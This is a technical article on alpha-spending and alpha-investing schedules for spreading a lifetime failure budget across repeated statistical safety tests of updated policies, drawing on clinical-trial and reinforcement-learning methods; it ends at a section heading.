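# Dividing a lifetime failure budget across repeated policy safety tests: alpha-spending and alpha-investing schedules

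## Repeated policy tests and the lifetime failure budget

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, such as which advertisement to show a website visitor, how to move a robot's joints, or how a language model should answer a request. A system that keeps learning after deployment replaces its policy repeatedly, and a careful operator tests each replacement before installing it. Because these tests rely on limited data, any of them can approve a policy that should have been rejected. The lifetime failure budget, δ, is the largest probability the operator will accept of making at least one such error across all the tests the system ever runs. A schedule divides this budget among the tests, often before anyone knows how many there will be. Statisticians developed most of the known schedules for clinical trials and for testing long series of scientific hypotheses. Researchers in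 reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by collecting rewards, have since adopted them.

### The update loop and its safety test

Each round starts from the incumbent policy, the one now in use. A training procedure proposes a candidate to replace it. The operator freezes the candidate so that it cannot change during testing, then runs a safety test, which approves the candidate only if the data reject the hypothesis that it is unsafe. If the candidate is approved, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the old one stays.

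Such loops can repeat quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can ship a new version as often as every five hours, after running it against evaluations to catch significant regressions. At that pace, they would run about 1,750 tests a year.

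*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gave the loop a statistical form that later work still builds on. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and a test level α. This level is the largest allowed probability of a false approval, which means approving a policy whose true expected performance is below the minimum. The data are trajectories, records of the states, actions and rewards in past episodes. The method uses a fifth of them as a training set to select a single candidate policy, and the other four fifths to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the minimum, the candidate passes. Otherwise, the method returns "No Solution Found".

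The candidate has not acted yet, so Thomas and colleagues estimate its performance from trajectories that other policies produced. They use importance sampling, which multiplies each trajectory's total reward by the probability of its actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the policy that took them. The average of these weighted totals is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, but it is noisy when the candidate differs a lot from the policies that produced the data.

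Splitting the data matters because a search is a long series of comparisons. Suppose the method tested two unsafe policies on the same data, each at level α, and returned whichever passed. It would err whenever either test erred, the probability of which can be as high as 2α, and a real search goes through far more than two policies. With the split, the method uses the test data to evaluate only one candidate.

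The amount of data the test needs depends on how the user computes the bound. A concentration inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, gives an exact guarantee but is very conservative. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, 50 trajectories were never enough to change the policy with this bound, but 900 were. With a bootstrap bound, which approximates the distribution by resampling the data, as few as 50 could be enough to improve the policy, but the guarantee is only approximate.

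### One test's guarantee, repeated

The guarantee covers one test. Thomas and colleagues also run the method in a loop, called Daedalus, where the probability of a false approval is at most α in each round. Over k rounds, the probability of at least one false approval is at most kα, capped at 1. (The original paper printed 2α by mistake; Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected it.) With α = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 at the twentieth test and no longer guarantees anything. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, note that any constant level makes the lifetime guarantee vacuous over an unlimited sequence of tests.

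That is only an upper bound, but the actual probability can still be high. If 20 unsafe candidates are tested independently and each passes with probability exactly 0.05, the chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false approval is therefore about 64%.

The example is deliberately harsh, since a decent training procedure will not propose unsafe policies every time and conservative tests err less often than their level allows. Thomas and colleagues, testing at 0.05, saw no false approvals in a small gridworld or on an advertising task, and rates below 0.6% on Mountain Car. But they used a variant of the loop that keeps its old test data after each approval, and its exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. The low rates on these three tasks also do not establish the rate on other tasks. Nor can one simply replace the bound kα with the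 smaller figure 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ that independence would give, because Thomas left open whether it holds for Daedalus, whose tests all depend on the same growing training set.

An operator can still choose a constant level, which limits the risk of each update rather than the risk over the lifetime. An operator who wants to limit the lifetime risk has to make the levels smaller.

### Why levels that sum to δ are enough

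The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false approval in the whole sequence of tests. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, note that controlling it is more common in clinical trials, which test few hypotheses and are overseen by regulators, than in fields that test thousands. Those fields tend to prefer limits on the share of approvals that are false, such as a limit on the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR). A lifetime failure budget δ is a limit on the familywise error rate, and the simplest way to stay within it is to give the k-th test a level α_k such that all the levels sum to δ or less.

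The proof takes a few lines. Let F_k be the event that the k-th test makes a false approval, so that P(F_k) ≤ α_k. Now count the false approvals over the system's lifetime. Whenever there is at least one, the count is at least 1, so the probability of at least one cannot exceed the expected count. The expected count is just the sum of the separate probabilities, however the events may be related. Hence

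P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃ or …) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It does not require the tests to be independent. If two errors tend to occur together, the sum counts their overlap twice, so the bound is loose but still valid.

Ignoring independence where it holds wastes very little of the budget. Twenty independent tests at level 0.0025, whose levels sum to 0.05, carry a true risk of at most 4.9%. Proving independence would let an operator raise each level only to about 0.00256, which hardly justifies the effort.

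To fit a policy loop, the argument must also allow for the k-th candidate's dependence on which policies passed earlier tests, which data they then collected, and how the training procedure used those data. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) handle this dependence for systems that modify themselves. They define error more broadly than Thomas and colleagues do, counting as false any approval of a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, including one that is exactly as good. They require that such a candidate pass the k-th test with probability at most α_k, given the entire history up to the start of that test. The operator may base α_k on that history but must set it before seeing any of the test's data, and the levels must sum to at most δ in every possible history. Averaging over histories then gives P(F_k) ≤ E[α_k], and the sum of these expectations is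 again at most δ.

The guarantee therefore requires each test to be valid given the tests before it. Tuning a candidate on its own test data breaks this condition, and adjusting the levels cannot repair it. Accounting errors can also void the guarantee. Failed and interrupted tests use up budget just as approvals do, and a restart that sets the test counter back to one spends the same budget twice. Wu and colleagues therefore have the operator record each level as spent before the data come in.

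They ran two rounds of this procedure with an image classifier, on a budget of 0.05. In each round they trained three branches from the incumbent at different learning rates, used separate development data to pick one, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 images drawn from a common pool. In the first test, at level 0.025, the candidate was right and the incumbent wrong on 3,941 images, and the reverse was true on 954, so the candidate passed and the second round trained from it. In the second test, at level 0.0083, the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the incumbent stayed. Together the two tests used 0.033 of the 0.05 budget. Two tests are far too few to measure an error rate, but the run shows how the accounting works on an actual model.

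### Power, and the price of a small level

An operator can avoid all false approvals by refusing every candidate. Lowering a test's significance level reduces its power, the probability that it approves a candidate that deserves approval.

The margin by which a candidate must beat the incumbent is easy to calculate in a simple case. Both policies attempt the same tasks, and each attempt is scored between 0 and 1. The candidate's score minus the incumbent's on each task lies between −1 and 1, and the true mean of these differences, μ, is the candidate's gain. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of n independent differences exceeds μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). Setting this bound equal to α gives a margin of t = √(2 ln(1/α)/n). The test approves the candidate if the observed average exceeds this margin, so a candidate with no gain passes with probability at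 most α.

For a candidate with a real gain μ, the same inequality works in the other direction. Except with probability β, the observed average falls short of μ by no more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n). The candidate therefore passes with probability at least 1 − β whenever μ exceeds the sum of the two margins. Solving for n gives the formula that Wu and colleagues state:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

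For a gain of 0.1, a level of 0.05 and a power of 90% (β = 0.1), the two square roots are 1.731 and 1.517. The square of their sum is 10.55, and multiplying by 2/0.01 = 200 gives about 2,110 pairs. The table repeats this calculation for tests that share a budget of 0.05 equally. It also gives the risk of testing the same number of unsafe, independent candidates at 0.05 each.

| Number of tests | Level of each, sharing 0.05 | Pairs needed per test | Lifetime risk at 0.05 per test |
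|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2,110 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2,680 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 3,140 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3,650 | 99.4% |

Making the level a hundred times smaller raises the number of pairs needed by only 73%, because the level enters the formula through a logarithm. The gain has a much larger effect because it enters through its square. Halving the gain from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the requirement, to about 8,440 pairs at level 0.05. The formula gives a number that is sufficient for this test, but a sharper test may need fewer pairs.

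This assumes that the operator can collect more data when the level falls. If the sample is capped, the loss of power can be severe. Wu and colleagues calculated the power of one of their tests for a gain of 0.1 and at most 512 observations. It was 28.7% at level 0.05 and 4.6% at level 0.05/110, which one of their schedules gives to the tenth test. The power was low partly because they had not tuned the test for gains that small. But they also calculated that no test at the lower level, with that cap and that kind of data, could have a power above 14.6%. Infinitely many levels with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, and Robertson and colleagues observe that the probability of rejecting any given hypothesis shrinks towards zero as well.

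### Two practices under one name

Statisticians usually write α for an error budget and commonly call dividing it up "alpha-spending", but they use that name for two different tasks.

One job is to test a single hypothesis repeatedly as data accumulate, which Robertson and colleagues call sequential testing. In a clinical trial, the hypothesis might be that a drug works no better than a placebo. Results come in patient by patient, and the investigators want to look at them several times in the hope of stopping early. Each look is another chance to reject a true hypothesis, so they spread one error level over the looks. The looks overlap in a known way, since each contains all the data from the one before, and trial statisticians can use that overlap instead of the union bound.

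The other job is to test many hypotheses, once each. Robertson and colleagues call this online testing. Hypotheses arrive in a stream, and the analyst must decide on each without knowing what the later ones will be or how many will come. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) traces this use of "alpha-spending" to Foster and Stine in 2008, and describes it as simply dividing an error budget among all the hypotheses, which is valid whatever the dependence between them. A sequence of candidate policies is such a stream.

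Confusing the two can void a guarantee. A schedule might give a candidate a level of 0.01 to cover all tests of that candidate. If an operator checks the accumulating data ten times and applies an ordinary test at 0.01 each time, the risk for this candidate alone can be well above 0.01, and the sum of the scheduled levels no longer bounds the lifetime risk.

A policy loop may well need both kinds of division at once, which Robertson and colleagues call "doubly sequential" testing. Tangri and Calliess built such a method, Dejavu, for policies trained in simulation. It collects trajectories of the incumbent in batches and checks the candidate after each batch. Dejavu controls error across these repeated checks with an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds whenever one chooses to stop collecting data, and across successive candidates with a schedule of significance levels.

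In medicine, the same combination arises in platform trials, which new treatments can join while others are still being tested. Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026), in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, point out that when a schedule adjusts a treatment's level as results on other treatments arrive, the level may be smaller at the third look than at the first, after the treatment has already been tested at the larger one. To avoid this problem, they count every undecided treatment against the budget until its result is in. Their proof assumes that results for different treatments are independent, which a shared control group can violate. Levels fixed in advance don't need this assumption, because the union bound holds without it.

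## Spending over a planned number of updates: Pocock, O'Brien–Fleming and Lan–DeMets

The easiest way to make test levels sum to δ is to fix the number of tests in advance. An operator who plans K updates can run each test at level δ/K. This uses the whole budget if exactly K updates follow, whereas an infinite series of levels always reserves part of the budget for updates that may never happen. Since the 1970s, statisticians have studied other ways to divide an error budget across repeated looks at one clinical trial, and some of their methods also apply to policy updates.

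### Why repeated looks inflate error

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo. At each look at the data, the statisticians calculate a z-statistic, which is the estimated benefit divided by its standard error. If the drug has no effect, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a single look with a threshold of 1.645 has about a 5% risk of a false positive. With several looks, the risk is higher because a chance result above the threshold at any one of them stops the trial with the wrong answer.

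Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, calculated how fast this risk grows in a trial of up to 1,000 patients. Their rule stops the trial once the probability of a benefit, given the data and a weak prior, exceeds 95%, which is almost the same as requiring a z above 1.645. For a useless drug, the risk of a false positive is 5% with one analysis, 8% with two, 13% with five, 17% with ten and 39% with an analysis after every patient. If the level stays constant, the risk approaches 100% as the number of analyses grows without limit. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 analyses and a target error rate of 2.5%. Without a correction for repeated analyses, the actual rate was 13–15%.

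Five looks at a level of about 0.05 thus produce a 13% risk, while five independent tests at 0.05 produce 23%. The looks carry less risk because they share patients, so their z-statistics tend to be high or low together. If one look covers n patients and a later one covers m, the correlation between their z-statistics is √(n/m). With five equally spaced looks, the correlation is 0.71 between the first and second and 0.89 between the fourth and fifth. Statisticians can use these correlations to calculate the overall risk of any set of thresholds.

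Some Bayesian statisticians deny that repeated looks at the data need any correction. They say the important quantity is the probability that the drug is useless given the data, and that this does not depend on how often anyone looked. Zhou and Ji simulated many trials with different true effects. When the prior matched the spread of true effects, about 5% of the trials that declared a benefit were wrong, even with 1,000 looks. When the prior was far too wide, 22.5% were wrong. Even the 5% result covers only the share of positive findings that are false, which is not what a lifetime failure budget limits.

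### Two boundaries for five looks

Pocock proposed in 1977 that a trial use the same threshold at every look. Two years later, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold that starts high and falls. At look k of K, the z-statistic must reach c·√(K/k). In both cases, a numerical search finds the constant that makes the overall risk exactly the chosen level. For five equally spaced looks at a two-sided level of 0.05, which counts large differences in either direction, Pocock's constant is 2.413 and O'Brien and Fleming's is 2.040.

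| Look | Share of the data | Pocock: z needed | Pocock: p-value needed | O'Brien–Fleming: z needed | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.634 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.281 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.040 | 0.041 |

A z-statistic multiplied by the square root of the sample size is proportional to the running total of the patients' results. The factor √(K/k) therefore means that the O'Brien–Fleming rule stops the trial when this total reaches a fixed value, whichever look that happens at. At the first of five looks, only a fifth of the patients have contributed, so their average benefit must be five times what would suffice at the last look. Under Pocock's rule, the average benefit at the first look must be √5, or about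 2.2, times what would suffice at the last.

Pocock's rule gives a trial of a very effective drug a good chance of stopping early. But a trial that runs to the end with a z of 2.2 fails under his rule, although it would have passed the two-sided threshold of 1.960 for a single look. O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold is 2.040, close to the single-look value, so a trial that never stops early loses little power because of the earlier looks.

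### From fixed looks to a spending function

Both boundaries require investigators to fix the number of looks before the trial begins and to space them equally, according to Penn State's course notes *Alpha Spending Function approach*. This is awkward when patients enrol at an uneven pace and the data review committee meets on set dates.

Slud and Wei took the first step away from fixed thresholds in 1982 by specifying how much error each look may use and deriving the threshold from it. The error used at look j is the probability, for a useless drug, that z crosses its threshold at look j after staying below the threshold at every earlier look. A trial can cross for the first time only once, so these probabilities sum to the overall risk.

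Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, replaced the list of amounts with a function. Let t be the information fraction, the share of the trial's planned total information accumulated so far, where information is the reciprocal of the variance of the estimated benefit. In a simple trial, t is the number of patients so far divided by the planned number. In a survival trial, it is the same ratio for deaths or other events. An error-spending function h(t) gives the total error the trial may use by the time it reaches t. It starts at h(0) = 0, never decreases, and ends at h(1) = δ, the total that trial statisticians call α. If the previous look was at t_{k−1}, a look at t_k may use h(t_k) − h(t_{k−1}).

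Two functions imitate the older boundaries. The Pocock-type function is

h(t) = δ · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

The expression in brackets runs from 1 to e, so its logarithm runs from 0 to 1. The function rises fastest at the start, at a rate of 1.72δ, and slows to 0.63δ by the end. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function is

h(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{δ/2}/√t)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and z_{δ/2} is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ/2. For δ = 0.05, this value is 1.960.

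The second formula comes from the running total. For a useless drug, the total behaves like Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no drift. Once the walk has reached a height c, it is, by symmetry, as likely to be above c as below it at any later time t. The probability of having reached c by time t is therefore twice the probability of being above c at time t, or 2 − 2Φ(c/√t). Setting c to z_{δ/2} makes this equal δ at t = 1. The formula thus gives the error spent by time t if someone watched the trial continuously and stopped it when the running total reached c. This version is for one-sided tests. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (Xu, Mütze and colleagues, 2024) uses 4 − 4Φ(z_{δ/4}/√t) for two-sided tests, which spends half the error in each direction.

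Because successive looks share data, the later thresholds can be lower. In a one-sided trial with δ = 0.05, the Pocock-type function and looks at t = 0.2 and t = 0.4, the first look may use 0.0148, which puts its threshold at z = 2.176. The second may use another 0.0114, which would require a threshold of 2.277 if the two looks shared no data. But some of the useless drugs with a high z at the second look had already crossed at the first, so they have already been counted. Allowing for this lowers the second threshold to 2.144. A useless drug exceeds that with probability 0.0160, but about 29% of this probability comes from trials that had crossed at the first look, which leaves the permitted 0.0114.

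The choice of function also affects the size of a trial. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* redesigned a completed multiple myeloma trial with two interim looks, at which the trial could stop for success or futility. The design needed 702 patients with an O'Brien–Fleming function and 838 with a Pocock function, or 19% more.

### What may stay open and what may not

The threshold at each look depends on the spending function and the looks up to that point, not on the timing or number of later looks. Suppose a committee has planned looks at t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, then decides to add one at t = 0.5. Under the Pocock-type function with δ = 0.05, the 0.0093 that the look at 0.6 would have used is split into 0.0048 for the new look and 0.0044 for the old one. The total used by t = 0.6 does not change. According to Zhu and Hu (2010), in *Sequential Monitoring of Response-Adaptive Randomized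 Clinical Trials*, trial monitoring boards usually prefer such a procedure because they can look at any time.

However, the calculation treats the times of the looks as unrelated to the results, so a committee that calls an extra look because the data seem promising undermines it. Investigators who can plan their looks may still gain by choosing the times well. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) cites earlier work on timing a single interim look to minimise the expected number of patients when the drug works. The best time was at about half of the planned patients with the Pocock-type function and about two thirds with the O'Brien–Fleming type.

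The maximum information must stay fixed because it is the denominator of t. A look at 300 patients is at t = 0.6 in a trial of 500 and at t = 0.3 in a trial of 1,000. The Pocock-type function allows an error of 0.0354 by that look in the smaller trial, but only 0.0208 in the larger one. Investigators who double the smaller trial after the look have therefore already used more error than the larger plan would have allowed. Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *The Safe Logrank Test*, consider the fixed maximum a serious weakness. A trial may reach its maximum size with a promising result that falls just short, and the investigators cannot then add patients and test again without losing control of the error. The planned looks have already used all of δ, so another test can only add to the chance that a useless drug crosses a threshold.

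### Levels for five policy updates

In a policy loop, the natural counterpart of the information fraction is the share of the declared updates, t = k/K. The k-th test gets the level

α_k = h(k/K) − h((k − 1)/K)

These levels sum to h(1) − h(0) = δ because the intermediate values of h cancel. For five updates with δ = 0.05, the levels are as follows.

| Update | t | Pocock-type level | Used so far | O'Brien–Fleming-type level | Used so far |
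|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0148 | 0.0148 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.0114 | 0.0262 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.0093 | 0.0354 | 0.0095 | 0.0114 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.0078 | 0.0432 | 0.0170 | 0.0284 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0068 | 0.0500 | 0.0216 | 0.0500 |

The Pocock-type schedule spends more of the budget on early tests, with a first level about 2.2 times its last. The O'Brien–Fleming-type schedule spends more on later tests and is much steeper, with a first level of about 0.0000117, less than a thousandth of its last. Under the O'Brien–Fleming-type schedule, a candidate with a gain of 0.1 would need about 4,780 pairs of results to have a 90% probability of passing the first Hoeffding test described earlier, and about 2,420 for the fifth.

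The arguments for the original boundaries no longer apply in the same way when these numbers serve as levels for separate candidates. Pocock wanted the same threshold at every look. In a trial, a constant threshold spends less new error at each look, because many ineffective drugs with a high z at a late look have already crossed the threshold at an earlier one, so the Pocock-type function slows down. Policy tests on fresh data have no such overlap, so an operator who wants the same threshold for every candidate should use equal levels of 0.01. The linear function h(t) = δt gives these levels. Zhu and Hu place it between the Pocock-type and O'Brien–Fleming-type functions.

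The O'Brien–Fleming design spends little of the error budget at the first look because that look covers only a fifth of the patients and acting on it ends the trial. This reason may not apply to a policy loop, where the first candidate can have as much test data as the fifth and approving it does not end the loop. An operator therefore needs another reason to save the budget for later, such as expecting later candidates to matter more.

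Over a long horizon, the O'Brien–Fleming-type function gives the early tests almost none of the budget. At Composer's fastest pace, there would be roughly 1,750 tests in a year. With δ = 0.05, the first 175 would share a failure probability of less than one billionth, so hardly any candidate could pass during the first five weeks. Under the Pocock-type function, the same 175 tests would share 0.0079.

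Tests are also harder to make accurate at very small levels. The usual trial boundaries assume that z follows a normal distribution, and Lewis (2023), in *An Introduction to Group Sequential Methods*, warns that this approximation may be much less reliable very early in a trial, when information is low. A policy loop can add up its levels without assuming normality, because the union bound works with any valid test, but each test must still be accurate at its own level. A bootstrap with B resamples cannot resolve probabilities much below 1/B, so a level of 0.0000117 requires at least 85,000 resamples, and even then the result depends on an approximation far out in the tail.

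Policies allow more freedom than trials in scheduling tests. An operator could declare a horizon of one year, let t be the fraction of the year that has passed, and give each test the increase in h since the previous test. The levels would sum to at most δ however many tests were run that year. Under the Pocock-type function, a first test on day 73 would get 0.0148, a second on day 146 would get 0.0114, and a third on day 147 would get only about 0.00014. The operator may even choose the dates based on earlier results, under the conditions that Wu and colleagues set for levels that depend on the past.

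### Where the analogy with a trial breaks down

Each candidate policy is a separate hypothesis, so the operator usually has no known correlation between the tests to exploit and must rely on the union bound. In the two-look example, the spending function allotted 0.0114 to the second look, but the overlap between the looks let the trial test at 0.0160. Without a known correlation, a second candidate policy can be tested only at 0.0114.

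An operator who copied the trial thresholds would overspend. Pocock's p-value of 0.0158, applied to five candidates, gives levels that sum to 0.079. If all five are unsafe and the tests are independent, the risk of at least one false approval is about 7.7% instead of 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's p-values also sum to too much, about 0.074. An operator can safely reuse the increments of the spending function, but not the p-value thresholds, which are higher because the looks in a trial share data.

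Different hypotheses can still share data, and accounting for that overlap may help. Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues (2025), in *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs*, studied cancer trials that test both overall survival and survival without the disease getting worse in the same patients. Simply splitting the error between these two outcomes ignores their close relationship. By estimating the correlation and using it to set the thresholds, they recovered about two thirds of the power that the split had lost for overall survival. At the planning stage, this reduced the number of deaths needed to reach the target power by about 5%.

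The corresponding case for machine learning is a series of modified models tested on one fixed dataset. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) considers this case for medical software, where good test data are scarce. Successive versions of a model often make similar predictions, so their results on the same patients are correlated. But the developer also learns something about the test data from each result, and the next version may exploit it. Feng and colleagues limit what the developer can learn by revealing only whether a version passed.

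Even so, every possible history of passes and failures could lead to a different next version. Over T tests, this makes 2ᵀ − 1 possible hypotheses, though the developer sees only T of them. For five tests there are 31, and splitting 0.05 equally among them leaves 0.0016 for each, compared with 0.01 on fresh data. Feng and colleagues use the correlation between versions, among other methods, to recover some of this loss. In their experiments, their procedures controlled the error rate and approved substantially more beneficial modifications than earlier methods for reusing test data. Collecting fresh data for each candidate is still simpler for operators who can do it.

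### Past the declared horizon

At t = 1, the whole budget is spent, so update K + 1 has a level of zero. No test on noisy data can approve a candidate at that level. The operator can either keep the incumbent permanently or accept more risk. The operator can legitimately declare a second horizon with a fresh budget of 0.05, but this raises the lifetime bound to 0.10. Ten yearly budgets of 0.05 would raise it to 0.50.

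Extending the horizon before the planned updates are finished can overspend the failure budget. Suppose an operator planned five updates with the Pocock-type function, has run four, and now wants ten in total. Recalculating t with K = 10 puts the four completed tests at t = 0.4 and leaves 0.0238 for the other six. But the operator set the first four levels under the old plan, and those tests have already used 0.0432. The total is therefore 0.067, which exceeds the budget of 0.05. With the O'Brien–Fleming-type function, the total is 0.076.

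Repeated extensions remove the limit on total spending. Suppose the operator starts with K tests at level δ/K and doubles the horizon each time it runs out. The first doubling adds K tests at δ/(2K), the second adds 2K tests at δ/(4K), and each later doubling likewise adds δ/2 to the total. With a planned budget of 0.05, the total reaches 0.30 after ten doublings, although each recalculation looked like an ordinary schedule for the new horizon.

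An operator who extends the plan must calculate the new test levels from the budget that remains. After four Pocock-type tests, 0.0068 remains, which allows 0.0011 for each of six further tests. The operator may decide to extend after seeing which candidates passed, but each new test must still be valid given the earlier ones. The operator therefore cannot add data to a rejected candidate's old sample and treat the result as a fresh test.

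Trial investigators face that last restriction too, and they can solve the problem with rules set in advance. Lewis describes "promising zone" designs, in which investigators may enlarge a trial by a certain amount if the interim result falls within a specified range. Ter Schure and colleagues drop the maximum size. Their anytime-valid test uses a running score whose expected value never exceeds 1 if the treatment has no effect. The probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so investigators can keep adding patients for as long as they like.

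A test that allows sampling to continue indefinitely usually has less power than one with a planned maximum sample. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation with 20 equally spaced looks, a boundary designed for that timetable detected a real benefit 86.1% of the time, against 72.3% for an anytime-valid test. When they monitored the data continuously, the anytime-valid test did better. So when testing a single candidate, declaring a maximum sample can be worthwhile if the operator intends to keep to it.

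Across candidates, an operator can also declare more updates than the loop ends up running. The guarantee still holds, but part of the budget goes unused, and how much depends on the schedule. If a loop planned for five updates ends after three, the Pocock-type schedule leaves 29% of its budget unused and the O'Brien–Fleming type leaves 77%.

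## Spending over an endless series: δ/k² and other summable schedules

An endless series of levels can be used without declaring the number of updates in advance. Its terms are all positive and sum to δ, so every candidate has some chance of approval, and the union bound holds no matter when the loop stops. Robertson and Wason (2018) point out in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* that the next level depends only on how many tests came before it. However, the levels must shrink towards zero, and the choice of series determines how fast.

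### From δ/k² to a catalogue

The best-known endless schedule makes the k-th level proportional to 1/k². The plain version, δ/k², overspends. It gives the whole budget to the first test, and because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, or about 1.645, a budget of 0.05 becomes 0.082. Dividing by π²/6 corrects this:

α_k = 6δ/(π²k²)

With δ = 0.05, the first three levels are 0.0304, 0.0076 and 0.0034. The first test uses 61% of the budget, and the first six use 91%.

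The series δ/(k(k+1)), which Wu and colleagues used for their image classifier, is easier to audit. Each term 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum. The first K tests therefore use exactly K/(K+1) of the budget, which leaves a tenth of δ after nine tests.

Levels can also fall by a constant factor, as in the halving schedule δ/2ᵏ that Robertson and Wason mention. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) generalises this to a "withdrawal rate" w, the share of the remaining budget that each test uses. The k-th level is w(1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹δ, and halving is the case w = 1/2. The paper's schedules are designed for repeated looks at one A/B test with no planned end, but levels that sum to δ work equally well for separate candidates.

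Other schedules fall more slowly than 1/k². Tian and Ramdas (2020), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, studied levels proportional to k^(−q), which have a finite sum for any q above 1. They used q = 1.1 on data from a large project that switches off mouse genes one at a time. Döhler, Meah and Roquain (2021), in *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward*, chose q = 1.6. Two logarithmic sequences eventually fall more slowly than any of these powers. Tian and Ramdas used levels proportional to 1/((k+1)·ln²(k+1)) in their simulations. Robertson and Wason used a sequence from Javanmard and Montanari, in which the k-th level is 0.0772·δ·ln(max(k, 2))/(k·e^√(ln k)). These levels sum to about 0.98δ, so the schedule is valid but leaves a little of the budget unused.

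Bax and colleagues also describe "headless" series, which drop the first few terms and scale up the rest. The idea works neatly with δ/(k(k+1)). Starting that series at its m-th term gives

α_k = mδ/((k + m − 1)(k + m))

and the first K tests use K/(K + m) of the budget. The operator can therefore set m to the number of tests that should use half of it.

The table gives levels for δ = 0.05. The effective horizon is the number of tests after which a schedule has used 90% of its budget.

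| Schedule | Level at k = 1 | Level at k = 10 | Level at k = 100 | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, δ/2ᵏ | 0.025 | 0.000049 | 4 × 10⁻³² | 4 |
| 6δ/(π²k²) | 0.030 | 0.00030 | 0.0000030 | 6 |
| δ/(k(k+1)) | 0.025 | 0.00045 | 0.0000050 | 9 |
| Proportional to k^(−1.6) | 0.022 | 0.00055 | 0.000014 | 27 |
| Proportional to 1/((k+1)·ln²(k+1)) | 0.025 | 0.00037 | 0.000011 | 113 |
| Withdrawal rate of 1% | 0.00050 | 0.00046 | 0.00018 | 230 |
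| Headless δ/(k(k+1)), m = 100 | 0.00050 | 0.00042 | 0.00013 | 900 |
| Proportional to k^(−1.1) | 0.0047 | 0.00038 | 0.000030 | 5.7 billion |
| Javanmard and Montanari's sequence | 0.0027 | 0.00019 | 0.000021 | more than 10¹⁸ |
| Equal split over 100 tests | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 90 |

### The horizon inside an endless series

Every test in these endless schedules gets some of the budget, but all the tests past the effective horizon together share at most a tenth of δ. With the scaled inverse square and δ = 0.05, all tests from the seventh onward share a total of 0.0047. At Composer's fastest pace of one version every five hours, the loop would reach the seventh test in about 30 hours, so an operator who picks this series because the loop has no planned end would spend most of the budget in the first day or two.

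The 90% mark is only a convention, and it can mislead when the series has a long tail. Tian and Ramdas's logarithmic series uses 90% of its budget by test 113 but reaches 99% only after about 4 × 10²⁰ tests. The inverse-square series reaches 90% at test 6 and 99% at test 61.

At the other extreme, a series can reserve budget for tests that nobody will run. With levels proportional to k^(−1.1), 45% of the budget is still unused after about 1,750 tests, which is a year at Composer's pace. With Javanmard and Montanari's sequence, 68% is unused. That sequence's levels stay below those of k^(−1.1) until about test 100,000, so its slower decline doesn't help an operator who runs a few thousand tests.

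An operator who knows that there will be at most 1,000 tests can cut the series off there and scale up the first 1,000 terms to sum to δ. The increase shows how much the series was holding back for later tests. Every level rises by only 0.06% in the inverse-square schedule but more than triples in Javanmard and Montanari's sequence. Robertson and Wason compared that sequence with an equal split over a known number of hypotheses, and the equal split had higher power with 50, 100 and 1,000 hypotheses.

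Tian and Ramdas make the connection between q and the horizon precise in a simple model, where each hypothesis has the same chance of deserving rejection and all real effects are the same size. For any number of tests N above one, the expected number of correct rejections rises and then falls as q increases, so there is a best q, which falls towards 1 as N grows. An operator who chooses q is therefore still guessing how long the loop will run. A wrong guess loses some power but, unlike a wrong declared horizon, never forces the loop to stop or requires a larger budget.

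### Why no endless series can treat all updates equally

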